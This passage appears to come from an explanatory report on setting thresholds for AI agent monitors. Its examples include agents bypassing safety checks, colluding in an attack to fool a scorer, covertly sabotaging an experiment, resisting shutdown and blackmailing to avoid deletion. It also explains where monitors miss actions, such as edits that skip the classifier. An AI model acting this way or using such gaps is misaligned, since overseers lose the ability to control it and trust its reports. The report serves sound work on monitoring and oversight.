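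A monitor should therefore have access to what the agent was told, and track what the agent does after finding evidence that contradicts it. But a monitor that receives the same false instructions might make the same mistake. In these tests, it could have classed the attacks as harmless because it had also been told that the targets were simulated. The person who sets up the monitor has to check such claims independently.

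### Trying again after a refusal

An agent that works around a block after being told not to looks more suspicious, but overeager agents also persist. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent retried it with an option that skipped the check.

Bayes' rule shows how strongly persistence after a block should count as evidence of malice. Suppose that 1% of blocked agents are malicious, and that malicious agents attempt a workaround after a block 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the others. Each attempt then multiplies the odds of malice by four. The probability rises from 1% to about 4% after one attempt and 14% after two. With the costs in the earlier table, the monitor should halt the agent after the second attempt.

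That calculation probably overstates the significance of the second workaround, because an agent that is overeager once is likely to be overeager again for the same reason. An agent that accepts the refusal could still be malicious and waiting for a better opportunity.

Some persistent agents know they are breaking the rules but are not malicious in the usual sense. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a hacking test. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

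Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realized the attack was out of scope and unethical. The agents joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help one another. They were not confused about permission, but they were trying to pass a test.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* classifies an action as misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if it caused harm without realizing it. By that definition, the attack on Hugging Face was misalignment. Whether the agent knew is also more useful than its final goal for deciding whether to halt it, because an agent that knowingly works around one limit may well do the same at the next.

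### What the agent writes about its reasons

An agent's written reasoning sometimes shows that a harmful action was deliberate. Before sabotaging the experiment, Gemini wrote that the key was "to intervene subtly", which is hard to explain as a mistake. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of a mistake, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that cause its behaviour.

In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model exposed this in 65% of runs and gave many reasons at once, including ethics, the law and the investors' interests. Aditya and Gerson then removed possible reasons from the files one at a time. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of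 any other single change, although ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together.

Looking inside the model does not yet solve this problem. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), AI investigators with tools for reading a model's internal activity were no better at predicting how changes to a prompt would alter its behaviour than investigators that had only the transcript.

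Comparing what an agent did with what it reported may be more informative. Lynch and colleagues ran the sabotage scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Other models often interfered too, but nearly always told the team. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, interfered openly in 13 runs. Kimi K2.6 was the only other model to conceal its interference, which it did in one run.

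An agent that openly overrides its user is not confused, but concealment is a stronger reason to halt because it keeps the user from knowing what to correct. The exact rates mean less, because Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario largely by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and Gemini often suspected a test. Auto mode's classifier could not compare the agent's actions with what it told the user, since the classifier never receives the agent's messages. A separate monitor could do so after the session.

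### Testing whether ambiguous instructions were to blame

Researchers can test for confusion by clarifying the instructions and seeing whether the misconduct stops. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) applied this test to Palisade Research's finding that some models sabotage their own shutdown. In Google DeepMind's version, a model solved maths problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the machine down. The model could then obey by running the command or try to finish its work.

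| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Shutdown may happen, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the maths is finished | 100% |

Each row covers 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. The 7% figure overstates the resistance because the researchers counted any other action, including saving results or submitting answers early, as a failure to comply. When Gemini failed to comply despite the simple warning, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress.

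Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguity explains the resistance better than a drive to survive, but did not rule out a mild preference for survival. The effect of clarifying the prompts depended on the wording. Palisade's clarified prompts reduced resistance without eliminating it, and they also worked less well in Google DeepMind's setup.

One commenter objected that a clear instruction may outweigh a model's reasons for avoiding shutdown without removing them, so they could reappear in situations that no instruction covers. One of the researchers replied that wanting to finish the assigned task is enough to explain the results, so the results are not evidence of a general drive. Both agree that models may resist shutdown to finish a task, but they disagree about whether that is already the worrying behaviour. Either way, clearer instructions would have prevented these actions.

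Other apparent misconduct has turned out to have a less alarming explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases, including the shutdown experiment. Their causes range from unclear instructions to trying too hard to complete the user's task. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The blackmail rate fell from 86% of runs to 18% when researchers removed a line in the prompt telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals.

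A change that stops misconduct doesn't prove that confusion caused it. In the discussion of *Why did my model do that?*, one of its researchers accepted that the evidence on o3's behaviour in one scenario was consistent with confusion about what the user wanted, but called it "far from conclusive".

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tested several explanations at once. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could act against its operators' wishes, for instance by marking a security alert about AI as spam. They varied 12 features independently across more than 600,000 runs with 23 models. Six of these, such as a threat to replace the model, affected what the model might gain by misbehaving. The other six included irrelevant text, the date and instructions not to misbehave.

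The two groups of features explained the models' behaviour about equally well. According to UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the features related to gain accounted for roughly 30% to 70% of the changes in behaviour, depending on the model. A conflict between the model's goals and its operators' multiplied the odds of misconduct by about 1.5, which would raise a 10% rate to about 14%. Instructions not to misbehave were also among the strongest influences.

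This study is stronger evidence than the shutdown experiment that models respond to incentives, though the even split partly reflects which features the researchers chose. Misconduct was also so rare at first that they had to modify the scenarios to produce it. If researchers adjust a scenario until a threatened model misbehaves, removing the threat may reduce the misconduct by chance alone. Järviniemi and colleagues limited this problem by using random combinations of features and models when they adjusted the scenarios.

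These methods need hundreds of repeated runs, so a monitor can't use them while a command is waiting. The monitor has to decide from the evidence it already has, and investigators can look for the cause later.

### Intent has no clear label

In the weapon tasks, the experimenters know whether the man in the picture is holding a gun, so they can mark every response as right or wrong. Nobody has a comparable record of why an AI agent acted. Real police officers face a similar difficulty, since a man with a gun may not intend to use it.

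Wrong labels can make a monitor look worse than it is. Suppose testers label 100 actions malicious, but 20 are really confused. A perfect monitor would class only 80 of the 100 as malicious, so its measured hit rate would be 80%. A monitor that catches 90% of malicious actions and wrongly classes 10% of confused ones as malicious would have a measured hit rate of 74%. Wrong labels can also make a monitor look better than it is. If the testers and the monitor both trust the agent's written reasoning, a false excuse there will fool both, and the test will count the monitor's miss as a correct answer.

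*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported real-world incidents, had its classifier label unclear cases as ordinary errors. That is sensible if most incidents are errors, but the cases labelled as scheming will then tend to be the blatant ones. A monitor would probably catch a larger share of those than of subtle cases.

Auto mode's miss rate is narrower for a similar reason. Anthropic measured it on 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The labels record that somebody objected but not what caused the action, and the set leaves out any action that nobody noticed.

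Even a careful investigation may not establish whether an action was malicious or confused. *Model Incrimination* studied six kinds of concerning behaviour without knowing any model's motives for certain, and relied on agreement between independent experiments. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic code check to a project, but existing errors blocked its change. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It did so less often when there were fewer errors, which suggests that it was avoiding work. It was no more likely to hide its work after taking a shortcut, but the investigators could not rule out that it knew the user would object.

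Testers can label actions as malicious or confused more reliably if they create the cause themselves. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which a model had to repay a friend. One version of the model also had secret instructions to send money to an address that differed from the friend's by one letter. For the other version, the researchers replaced the friend's address with the false one throughout the record. Both versions appeared to pay the wrong person, but only the first had been told to. However, real malice may not resemble malice that researchers wrote into a prompt.

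Finding the cause of a real incident requires an investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, wants companies to log incidents systematically and examine what drove the most serious ones. Investigators need to rerun the agent from the same starting point, so a monitor that halts an agent should save the full transcript and a copy of the agent's files. If the agent used outside services, these records may not be enough to recreate what happened.

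## Different thresholds for flagging, blocking and halting

A mistaken flag takes some of a reviewer's time, a mistaken block makes the agent try again, and a mistaken halt can end hours of work. A monitor that can do all three therefore needs three thresholds, even if it produces only one score.

A player in the shooter game who finds a man slightly suspicious can only shoot him or do nothing, and can't undo a shot. With an agent, failing to stop a harmful action is more often the mistake that can't be undone. A user can approve a wrongly blocked command a minute later, but may never recover deleted data.

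### Three thresholds on one score

These invented costs, in minutes, extend the earlier examples:

| | Harmless action | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flag | 0.5 | 500 |
| Block | 2 | 100 |
| Halt | 30 | 30 |

Reading a flag takes half a minute, and reading it promptly halves the damage. Blocking an action still leaves 100 minutes of expected harm because some agents will find another route. Weighting the losses by the probability of harm, as in the single-cutoff calculation, gives the probability above which each response has the lowest expected loss. The table below lists these cutoffs and converts them into criteria for a monitor with a d' of 3.6, when 1 action in 10,000 is harmful.

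| Response | Probability cutoff | Criterion c | Harmful actions above it | Harmless actions above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.1% | 0.64 | 88% | 1 in 140 |
| Block | 0.37% | 1.01 | 79% | 1 in 400 |
| Halt | 29% | 2.30 | 31% | 1 in 49,000 |

The thresholds for flagging and blocking are close together, while the one for halting is far above both. If reviewers read flags so late that they could prevent only a tenth of the damage, flagging would never be the cheapest response, so the monitor should block at 0.22% and above and allow everything below.

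Using a single score to decide when to halt is a simplification, because the best cutoff also depends on how likely the agent is to be malicious. Designers also divide the responses differently. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a 2026 framework with an intermediate response called "steer", which pauses the action while the system adds guidance or asks a person. The framework's "block" response ends the whole task, so it needs a threshold suited to a halt. Each organization using the framework sets its own thresholds.

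### How false alarms add up

Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests. Over a session of n harmless actions, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of p per action is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 0.4% chance of raising a false alarm on each action, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 judged actions is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. If every alarm halted the agent, false alarms would end more than half of such sessions.

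Errors are rarely independent, because the same unusual project or vague request can cause several in one session. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if the false alarm rate per action is p and a session has n actions, the rate per session can then be anywhere from p to np, which here is 0.4% to 80%. It is lowest when all the false alarms fall in a few sessions where the monitor blocks everything, and highest when no session has more than one.

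Correlation does not change the average number of false alarms, which is 0.8 per session in this example. It changes how many sessions have any, and how many those sessions have. Suppose that after one false block, the monitor wrongly blocks the next action half the time, perhaps because the agent retries something similar. If the overall rate stays at 0.4%, only about a third of sessions have a false alarm, but the alarms tend to come in runs.

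Anthropic reports auto mode's errors per action, not how they were spread across sessions. Its *Running auto mode in production* gives a rough idea from one customer, whose team found at least one refusal in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. Some of those refusals were presumably correct. Even if all were mistakes, independent errors at a rate of 0.4% per action would produce that figure in sessions of only 26 judged actions. Longer sessions would suggest that the errors were clustered or the error rate was lower.

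### Counting refusals before stopping

Anthropic points out that most false alarms in auto mode lead to one retry instead of ending the session, because control returns to the user only after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total.

A rule that halts the agent after three flags in a row will rarely stop a harmless session if false alarms are independent. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about one in 79,000 harmless sessions of 200 actions would trigger it. With the clustering in the example above, roughly one in ten would. A designer who simply cubes 0.4% could therefore underestimate the number of mistaken halts by a factor of thousands.

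The limit of 20 refusals in total has a different weakness. An agent that works long enough will reach it through the monitor's errors alone, after an average of 5,000 harmless actions if the monitor wrongly refuses 0.4% of them. OpenAI's Codex avoids this by applying a limit of 10 refusals to the last 50 reviews, so old refusals stop counting. Its count also restarts with each turn.

A monitor can also weigh the alarms against the quiet steps between them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, do this with a running total that starts at 1. At each step, X is 1 if a warning rule fires and 0 if it doesn't, and the monitor multiplies the total by

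e^(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^λ)

where p₀ is the rate of warnings to expect in a run that needs no help, and λ controls how much each warning counts. The monitor intervenes when the total reaches 1/α.

Suppose p₀ is 10%, e^λ is 4 and α is 5%. A warning multiplies the total by about 3.1, and a quiet step multiplies it by about 0.77. Three warnings in a row raise the total to 29, past the limit of 20. But if only one step in ten produces a warning, the total shrinks by 71% every ten steps, so false alarms at that rate don't build up as they do under a fixed limit. If the chance of a warning in a harmless run never exceeds p₀, whatever happened earlier, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the limit.

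Clustered false alarms break that condition, which is hard to check. Chen and colleagues instead search past runs for combinations of signs, such as a repeated action followed by a tool failure, that are rare on average in most runs that need no help but common in most runs that do. With a small coding agent, their monitor cut the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 34% and raised the share of correct outputs from 18.3% to 21.6%. It also intervened in 13.6% of the runs that needed no help. That rate might be tolerable for an agent that usually fails, but it would be high if most runs succeeded.

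Repeated alarms can also make a monitor more lenient. *RATION* (2026) describes an access-control system that blocks any call that breaks a hard rule. When an agent passes a softer limit, such as one on its accumulated activity, the system holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises that limit by half to avoid interrupting the agent again at the same level of activity. After five such interventions, the limit is 7.6 times its original value. This suits a task that is larger than expected, but a malicious agent could raise its own limit by persisting, whereas auto mode treats persistence as a reason to stop.

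### What OpenAI's reviewer refused and missed

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex continued by a safer route after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of 3.

The snapshot does not show how many of the 7 refusals were correct. In a separate sample of real requests, the reviewer approved 99.1%. Even if every refusal in that sample was a mistake, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.9% of reviewed requests and 0.07% of all actions. At that rate, and assuming independent errors, a session of 200 actions that sends about 14 to review would have roughly a 12% chance of at least one mistaken refusal. If all 200 went to review, the chance would be 84%. Sending fewer harmless actions to review therefore prevents false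 alarms without raising the threshold. OpenAI advises users who get too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox's boundary first.

Trębacz and colleagues measured the hit rate mainly on synthetic cases, because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions:

| Test | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers | 90.3% |
| Planted instructions to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
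| Planted instructions of all kinds, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a test of whole runs | 96.1% |

Most of the extra misses in the third row were cases that the reviewer judged too minor to refuse, and the researchers often agreed. In the 96.1% figure, a run counts as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it. Hits add up over a run just as false alarms do, so this figure is not comparable with a per-action rate. Some of the damage may also come before the refusal.

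A mistaken refusal does less harm when the user can override it. The user's approval covers one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and may refuse it again if policy doesn't let users authorize such actions.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against scheming. A model that hides its intentions can avoid review by staying inside the sandbox, and any request it makes may look harmless. Testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands the user had not authorized. The hit rates above come from actions that look dangerous on inspection, and lowering the threshold will not help much against actions that look ordinary.

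### A lenient threshold and a strict one

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured what happens when the same detector has to flag single actions and halt whole runs. In the study, one agent holds a secret, such as a password-like token for a software system, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret over up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times and then shares it.

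The detector is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It scores each call to the model just before the model writes its output. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe would flag 5% of the calls in control runs, where nobody asks for the secret, then tested it on new runs of the open model Qwen3-32B.

The probe flagged 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret and 5.5% of the calls in runs where the agent never gave in. In runs where the second agent asked for the secret, 24% of the probe's flags were on calls that leaked it. Precision would be far lower in ordinary use. If 1 call in 10,000 leaked a secret, and the probe had a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, fewer than 1 in 600 of its flags would be correct.

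The runs where the agent kept refusing had a median of 23 scored calls. At the nominal rate of 5% per call, independent errors would put at least one flag in about 69% of them. The actual figure was 59%, because flags clustered in the same runs. Halting on any flag would still have stopped most harmless runs, so Raghav also tried a stricter threshold:

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
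| Leaking calls flagged | 31 of 38 | 8 of 38 |
| Leaking runs flagged by the time of the leak | 33 of 38 | 10 of 38 |
| Refusing runs flagged | 30 of 51 | 2 of 51 |
| Control runs flagged | 12 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Flags that were real | 24% | 62% |

Raghav recommends using the lenient threshold to send a call for a further check and the strict one to halt the agent. The strict threshold's results are probably optimistic, because Raghav chose it on the test runs. A strict threshold chosen on the training runs flagged 29% of the refusing test runs instead of about 5%.

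Testers have to measure a halting threshold on whole runs, which takes more data than measuring it on single actions. Gao calculates that they need at least 59 independent harmless runs, rather than 59 actions from one run, to be 95% confident that a threshold wrongly stops no more than 5% of harmless runs.

Requiring a second detector to agree before halting did not help. At thresholds that halted at most 5% of refusing runs, the best combination caught 9 of the 38 leaking runs, while the probe alone caught 10. Both detectors tried as the second check read the same conversation as the agent, and they missed most leaks at such strict settings. Raghav suggests giving the second check different information, such as the drafted reply.

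These results come from six very similar scenarios, and the secrets were exact strings that a simple text filter could have caught. The probe also seems to detect upcoming disclosures more than rule violations. When the agent shared the secret immediately after reading it, the probe flagged at least 97% of cases, even when the operator allowed sharing. Flagging a permitted disclosure requires only a short check, but halting the agent would stop legitimate work.

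*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a monitor that looks for repetitive patterns in a coding agent's actions. At its strict setting, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. The paper describes that setting as suitable for automatic resets, where false alarms are very disruptive.

### Whether stopping the agent helps

The value of a halt also depends on what happens next. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, study monitors that predict failure and restart the agent from scratch. Let q be the chance that the current attempt would succeed if it continued, and r the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. H is the share of failing attempts that trigger an alarm, and FA is the share of successful ones that do. If the fresh attempt is independent of the old one, restarting on every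 alarm changes the success rate by

(1 − q) × H × r − q × FA × (1 − r)

The left-hand term counts failures that a restart turns into successes, and the right-hand term counts successes that it turns into failures. Suppose half of attempts would succeed, and the monitor correctly classifies 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures. At that accuracy, the monitor lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if a fresh attempt can never succeed, leaves it unchanged if a fresh attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and raises it by 35 points if a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time.

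Jain and Vedam collected 194 runs on 19 problems from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. They used the recorded runs to estimate the effect of restarting any attempt that had not succeeded after 16 of its 30 model calls. On seven problems, this raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.3 percentage points, but the whole gain came from one failed attempt. The same rule lowered the success rate of DeepSeek V4 Flash by 42 points, from 69% to 26%, because that model often needed more than 16 calls to finish.

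The gain for Luna did not recur on new problems. On the hardest ones, a fresh attempt never succeeded in the 14 calls that remained after a restart, so even a perfect failure alarm would not have increased the estimated number of successes. Jain and Vedam also compared continuing with restarting at six points in the runs. None of the 103 comparisons with usable data was clear enough to recommend either choice for a particular problem. With only five attempts per problem and model, this is weak evidence that the choices are equally good. The experiments based restarts on the number of calls elapsed, not on a trained monitor's alarms.

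### The break-even false-alarm rate

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured the loss from unnecessary restarts in simulated robot arms controlled by an AI model. To estimate the value of an alarm, they saved the state of the simulation at many points and ran 128,340 replays from them, letting the robot continue in some and making it perform a recovery movement in others. They used the recorded runs to calculate the loss from a full reset.

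Resetting a failing attempt early saves the time it would have wasted. Resetting an attempt that would have succeeded costs a reset and a new attempt. The break-even false-alarm rate is the rate at which those costs cancel the savings:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × (share of failures detected × saving per detected failure) / cost of an unnecessary reset

where p is the share of attempts that fail. One robot failed 13.7% of the time, so p/(1 − p) is 0.159. A monitor that noticed when the arm had stopped making progress detected 88% of the failures. It did so at step 133 of 220 on average, which saved 87 steps.

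The researchers counted a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset, which makes 87 steps equivalent to about 0.09 resets. An unnecessary reset was equivalent to about 1.24 resets, including the new attempt and any further retries. The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore 0.159 × 0.88 × 0.09 / 1.24, or about 1%. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so never intervening would have been better by this measure.

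A detector that recognized every failure at the very start would save more, but its unnecessary resets would still have to be rare. Across the two main robot settings, if it reset more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded, those resets would lose more than it saved by catching every failure.

The extra loss from acting on the same alarms fell by a factor of 3 to 13 when the robot used a gentler response, which was to pause, release what it was holding if necessary, and pull back before continuing. Even so, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening in the two main settings. One monitor did better than never intervening in some tests with a deliberately weakened robot that failed much more often, as the formula predicts.

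All the failures in *RESCUE* were attempts that ran out of time. Stopping an agent before it deletes a database saves much more than a few wasted steps, so the 2.0% to 3.3% range does not apply to safety monitors, although the same formula works with different values for harm and lost time. Suppose 1 session in 1,000 contains an action that would do 1,000 minutes of harm, a halt wastes 30 minutes, and the monitor halts half of the harmful sessions in time. Each correct halt saves 970 minutes, so the monitor breaks even if it wrongly halts (1/999) × 0.5 × 970 / 30, or about 1.6%, of harmless sessions.

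If a session has 200 independent actions, a false-alarm rate of 1.6% per session is about one false alarm per 12,000 actions. Auto mode wrongly blocks about one action in 250. That rate is acceptable when the agent only has to retry after a mistaken block, but it would be nearly 50 times too high if every block halted the agent.

### How many flags people can read

Each flag takes little effort to review, but a review team can read only so many. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million judged actions a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a monitor with a d' of 3.6 can flag actions but not block them. With the earlier costs, the monitor should flag any action with more than a 0.1% chance of harm, which would produce about 74,000 flags a day.

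Three reviewers who each spend half a minute per flag and six hours a day reviewing can read 2,160 flags a day. To stay within that limit, the designer has to raise c from 0.64 to about 1.8. The reviewers would then see about 500 of the 1,000 harmful actions, along with about 1,600 false alarms. Keeping the lower threshold would take more than 100 reviewers, so the team's capacity determines the threshold in this example, rather than how harmful a single mistake is.

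A team should also plan to review fewer flags than it has time for, because people pay less attention as harmless cases accumulate. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined 510 alarms from agent-safety monitors and found that 39% to 58% were false, depending on the monitor and the dataset. It warns that repeated false alarms make people trust a monitor less and respond less readily to later alarms.

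When people can review only a fixed number of cases, the monitor that finds the most harm is the one that puts the most harmful cases at the top of its list. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared ways to find runs in which an agent wrongly claims to have finished its task. With the same number of reviews, simple classifiers that count words found four to eight times as many of these runs as the best language model judge. The classifiers had learned from labelled examples of similar runs, so a company would need to collect labelled examples for its own agents.

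If flags arrive faster than people read them, the delay keeps growing. With 2,500 flags a day and reviewers who can read 2,160, the backlog after 30 days is about 10,000 flags, or nearly five days of work. Designers accept a lower threshold for flags than for blocks so that reviewers can limit the damage, but a reviewer who reaches a flag five days late seldom can. The designer can raise the threshold, have an automated reviewer with additional information read the flags first, or block the worst cases instead of leaving them in the queue.

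## Testing a threshold and keeping it right

Every threshold calculation depends on a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which the designer has to estimate from a limited number of cases. The estimates can also go out of date when the agent, the monitor or the work changes.

### Choosing on one set and measuring on another

A designer can set and check a threshold in five steps:

1. Collect harmless actions from real traffic and harmful actions with checked labels. Divide both into two sets, keeping all the cases from one project in the same set.
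2. Score the first set and calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, which gives the whole ROC curve.
3. Choose a point on that curve using the base rate and the costs.
4. Fix the threshold and measure both rates once on the second set.
5. In use, review random samples of flagged and unflagged actions, and repeat the test whenever the agent, the monitor or the prompt changes.

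*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several statistical methods for deciding when to raise an alarm and found that calibrating a single threshold works well, as long as the score is informative.

The second set is necessary because a threshold that looks best on one set of cases does so partly by luck. Kudum and colleagues chose the cutoff for their warning card that put the hit rate furthest above the false-alarm rate on 160 patches. The difference was 24 percentage points on those patches, but only 5 on the next 160 and 20 on the final 400.

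Sometimes the gap between the two sets is too large to be likely by chance. Gao tested monitors that read an agent's internal activity to predict whether it would obey a planted instruction. Thresholds that should have given false alarms on at most 10% of harmless cases gave them on 18.7% to 20% of the test cases. A rate of 18.7% or more would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so the test cases almost certainly differed from the earlier ones in some way that raised the rate.

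*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found a larger gap in a guardrail based on text similarity. The guardrail's threshold produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On replies to new kinds of requests with new source formats, it flagged 7.8% from one model and 35.9% from the other. Testing on a random half of the original data would not have revealed this. It is better to draw the second set from later traffic, or from teams that contributed nothing to the first.

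### How precise a measured rate is

Auto mode's miss rate of 17% on real overeager actions comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases. The Wilson interval, a standard method, gives a range of plausible true values for a proportion p measured on n independent cases. For 95% confidence it is

[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n)

If the monitor misses 9 of 52 harmful actions, the interval for its miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is much more precise, since about 40 false alarms in 10,000 actions give an interval of 0.3% to 0.5%. If the false-alarm rate is 0.4%, a miss rate of 9% implies a d' of 4.0 and a c of 0.7, while a miss rate of 30% implies a d' of 3.2 and a c of 1.1. Estimating the miss rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 220 harmful actions.

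Because errors cluster within sessions, a designer should resample whole sessions instead of single actions when calculating the interval.

Language models can also give different verdicts on the same input. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, submitted the same 24 harmful actions to Claude Code's monitor three times, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16. Running each test case several times shows how much of a difference between two monitors could be due to this variation.

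When a test of n independent cases finds no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n, as used earlier for OpenAI's top-level alerts. This rule of three holds because the chance of seeing no failures at a true failure rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A monitor that catches 20 of 20 harmful actions in a test could therefore still miss up to about 15% of harmful actions in general (the exact limit is 14%). The same formula gives the 59 harmless runs that Gao requires for a 5% limit on false alarms, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. For a 0.4% limit, the formula gives 748 runs.

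The rule applies only to new cases of the same kind as those tested. The text-similarity guardrail raised no false alarms in 192 replies, which put the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 1.6%, but its rates on new kinds of requests were far higher.

Counting related cases as independent also makes the limit too low. In Trajectory Labs' test, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models when auto mode was on. If the attacks were independent, the limit would be 0.4%, but they were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. For a new scenario, the limit is closer to 3/72, or 4%. The result is also weak evidence about auto mode, because attacks on the same models without a monitor succeeded only 0.09% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one success would be expected in 720 attacks.

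### One monitor, many miss rates

An error rate belongs to a test set as well as to a monitor. Auto mode's measured miss rate has ranged from 6% to 81%:

| Harmful actions in the test | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in the study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions that somebody noticed | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous infrastructure tasks, November 2026 | 24 | 54% |
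| Ambiguous infrastructure tasks, April 2026 | 142 | 81% |

Auto mode changed between some of these tests, so not all of the variation comes from the cases.

The 81% comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they could cover, and whether they concerned a test or live environment. A fixed answer key for each request listed the targets the agent was allowed to change, which were next to similar targets it had to leave alone.

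| | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| 160 actions that the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

Auto mode exempts edits inside the project folder, so more than a third of the actions never reached the classifier, and no threshold could have caught them. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited the file that recorded the job's state, which had the same effect.

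Ji and colleagues argue that version control, the safeguard Anthropic relies on for these edits, is weaker when a project file controls live operations and the edit happens during an automated session. It is unknown how often real projects work that way. The simulated environments were missing commands, which probably made such edits more common.

Even among the actions it judged, the classifier blocked 30% of the harmful ones and 32% of the harmless ones. That gives a d' of about zero, compared with 3.6 on Anthropic's own tests. Moving the threshold would have reduced one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

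Results from Yang and colleagues suggest why. They ran the same tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Of the 143 harmful actions the three agents proposed, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. In one case, a user asked an agent to remove old files belonging to a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to remove only the user's own files, but the user hadn't mentioned that limit in the request.

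Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating the permitted environment, owner and component (or, for branches, which ones were protected), and submitted the same actions again:

| | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
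| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

For Claude Code, d' rose from about zero to about 3.5, but this figure is rough because there were only 24 harmful actions. The monitor could apply a rule once it was given one. But the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which users' instructions seldom are.

Both sides have a fair case. Anthropic's 17% figure covers cases from ordinary work in which an agent overstepped and somebody noticed. Ji and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test and say their figure does not contradict Anthropic's. If a user asks an agent to delete old files without saying whose, the monitor has little to enforce.

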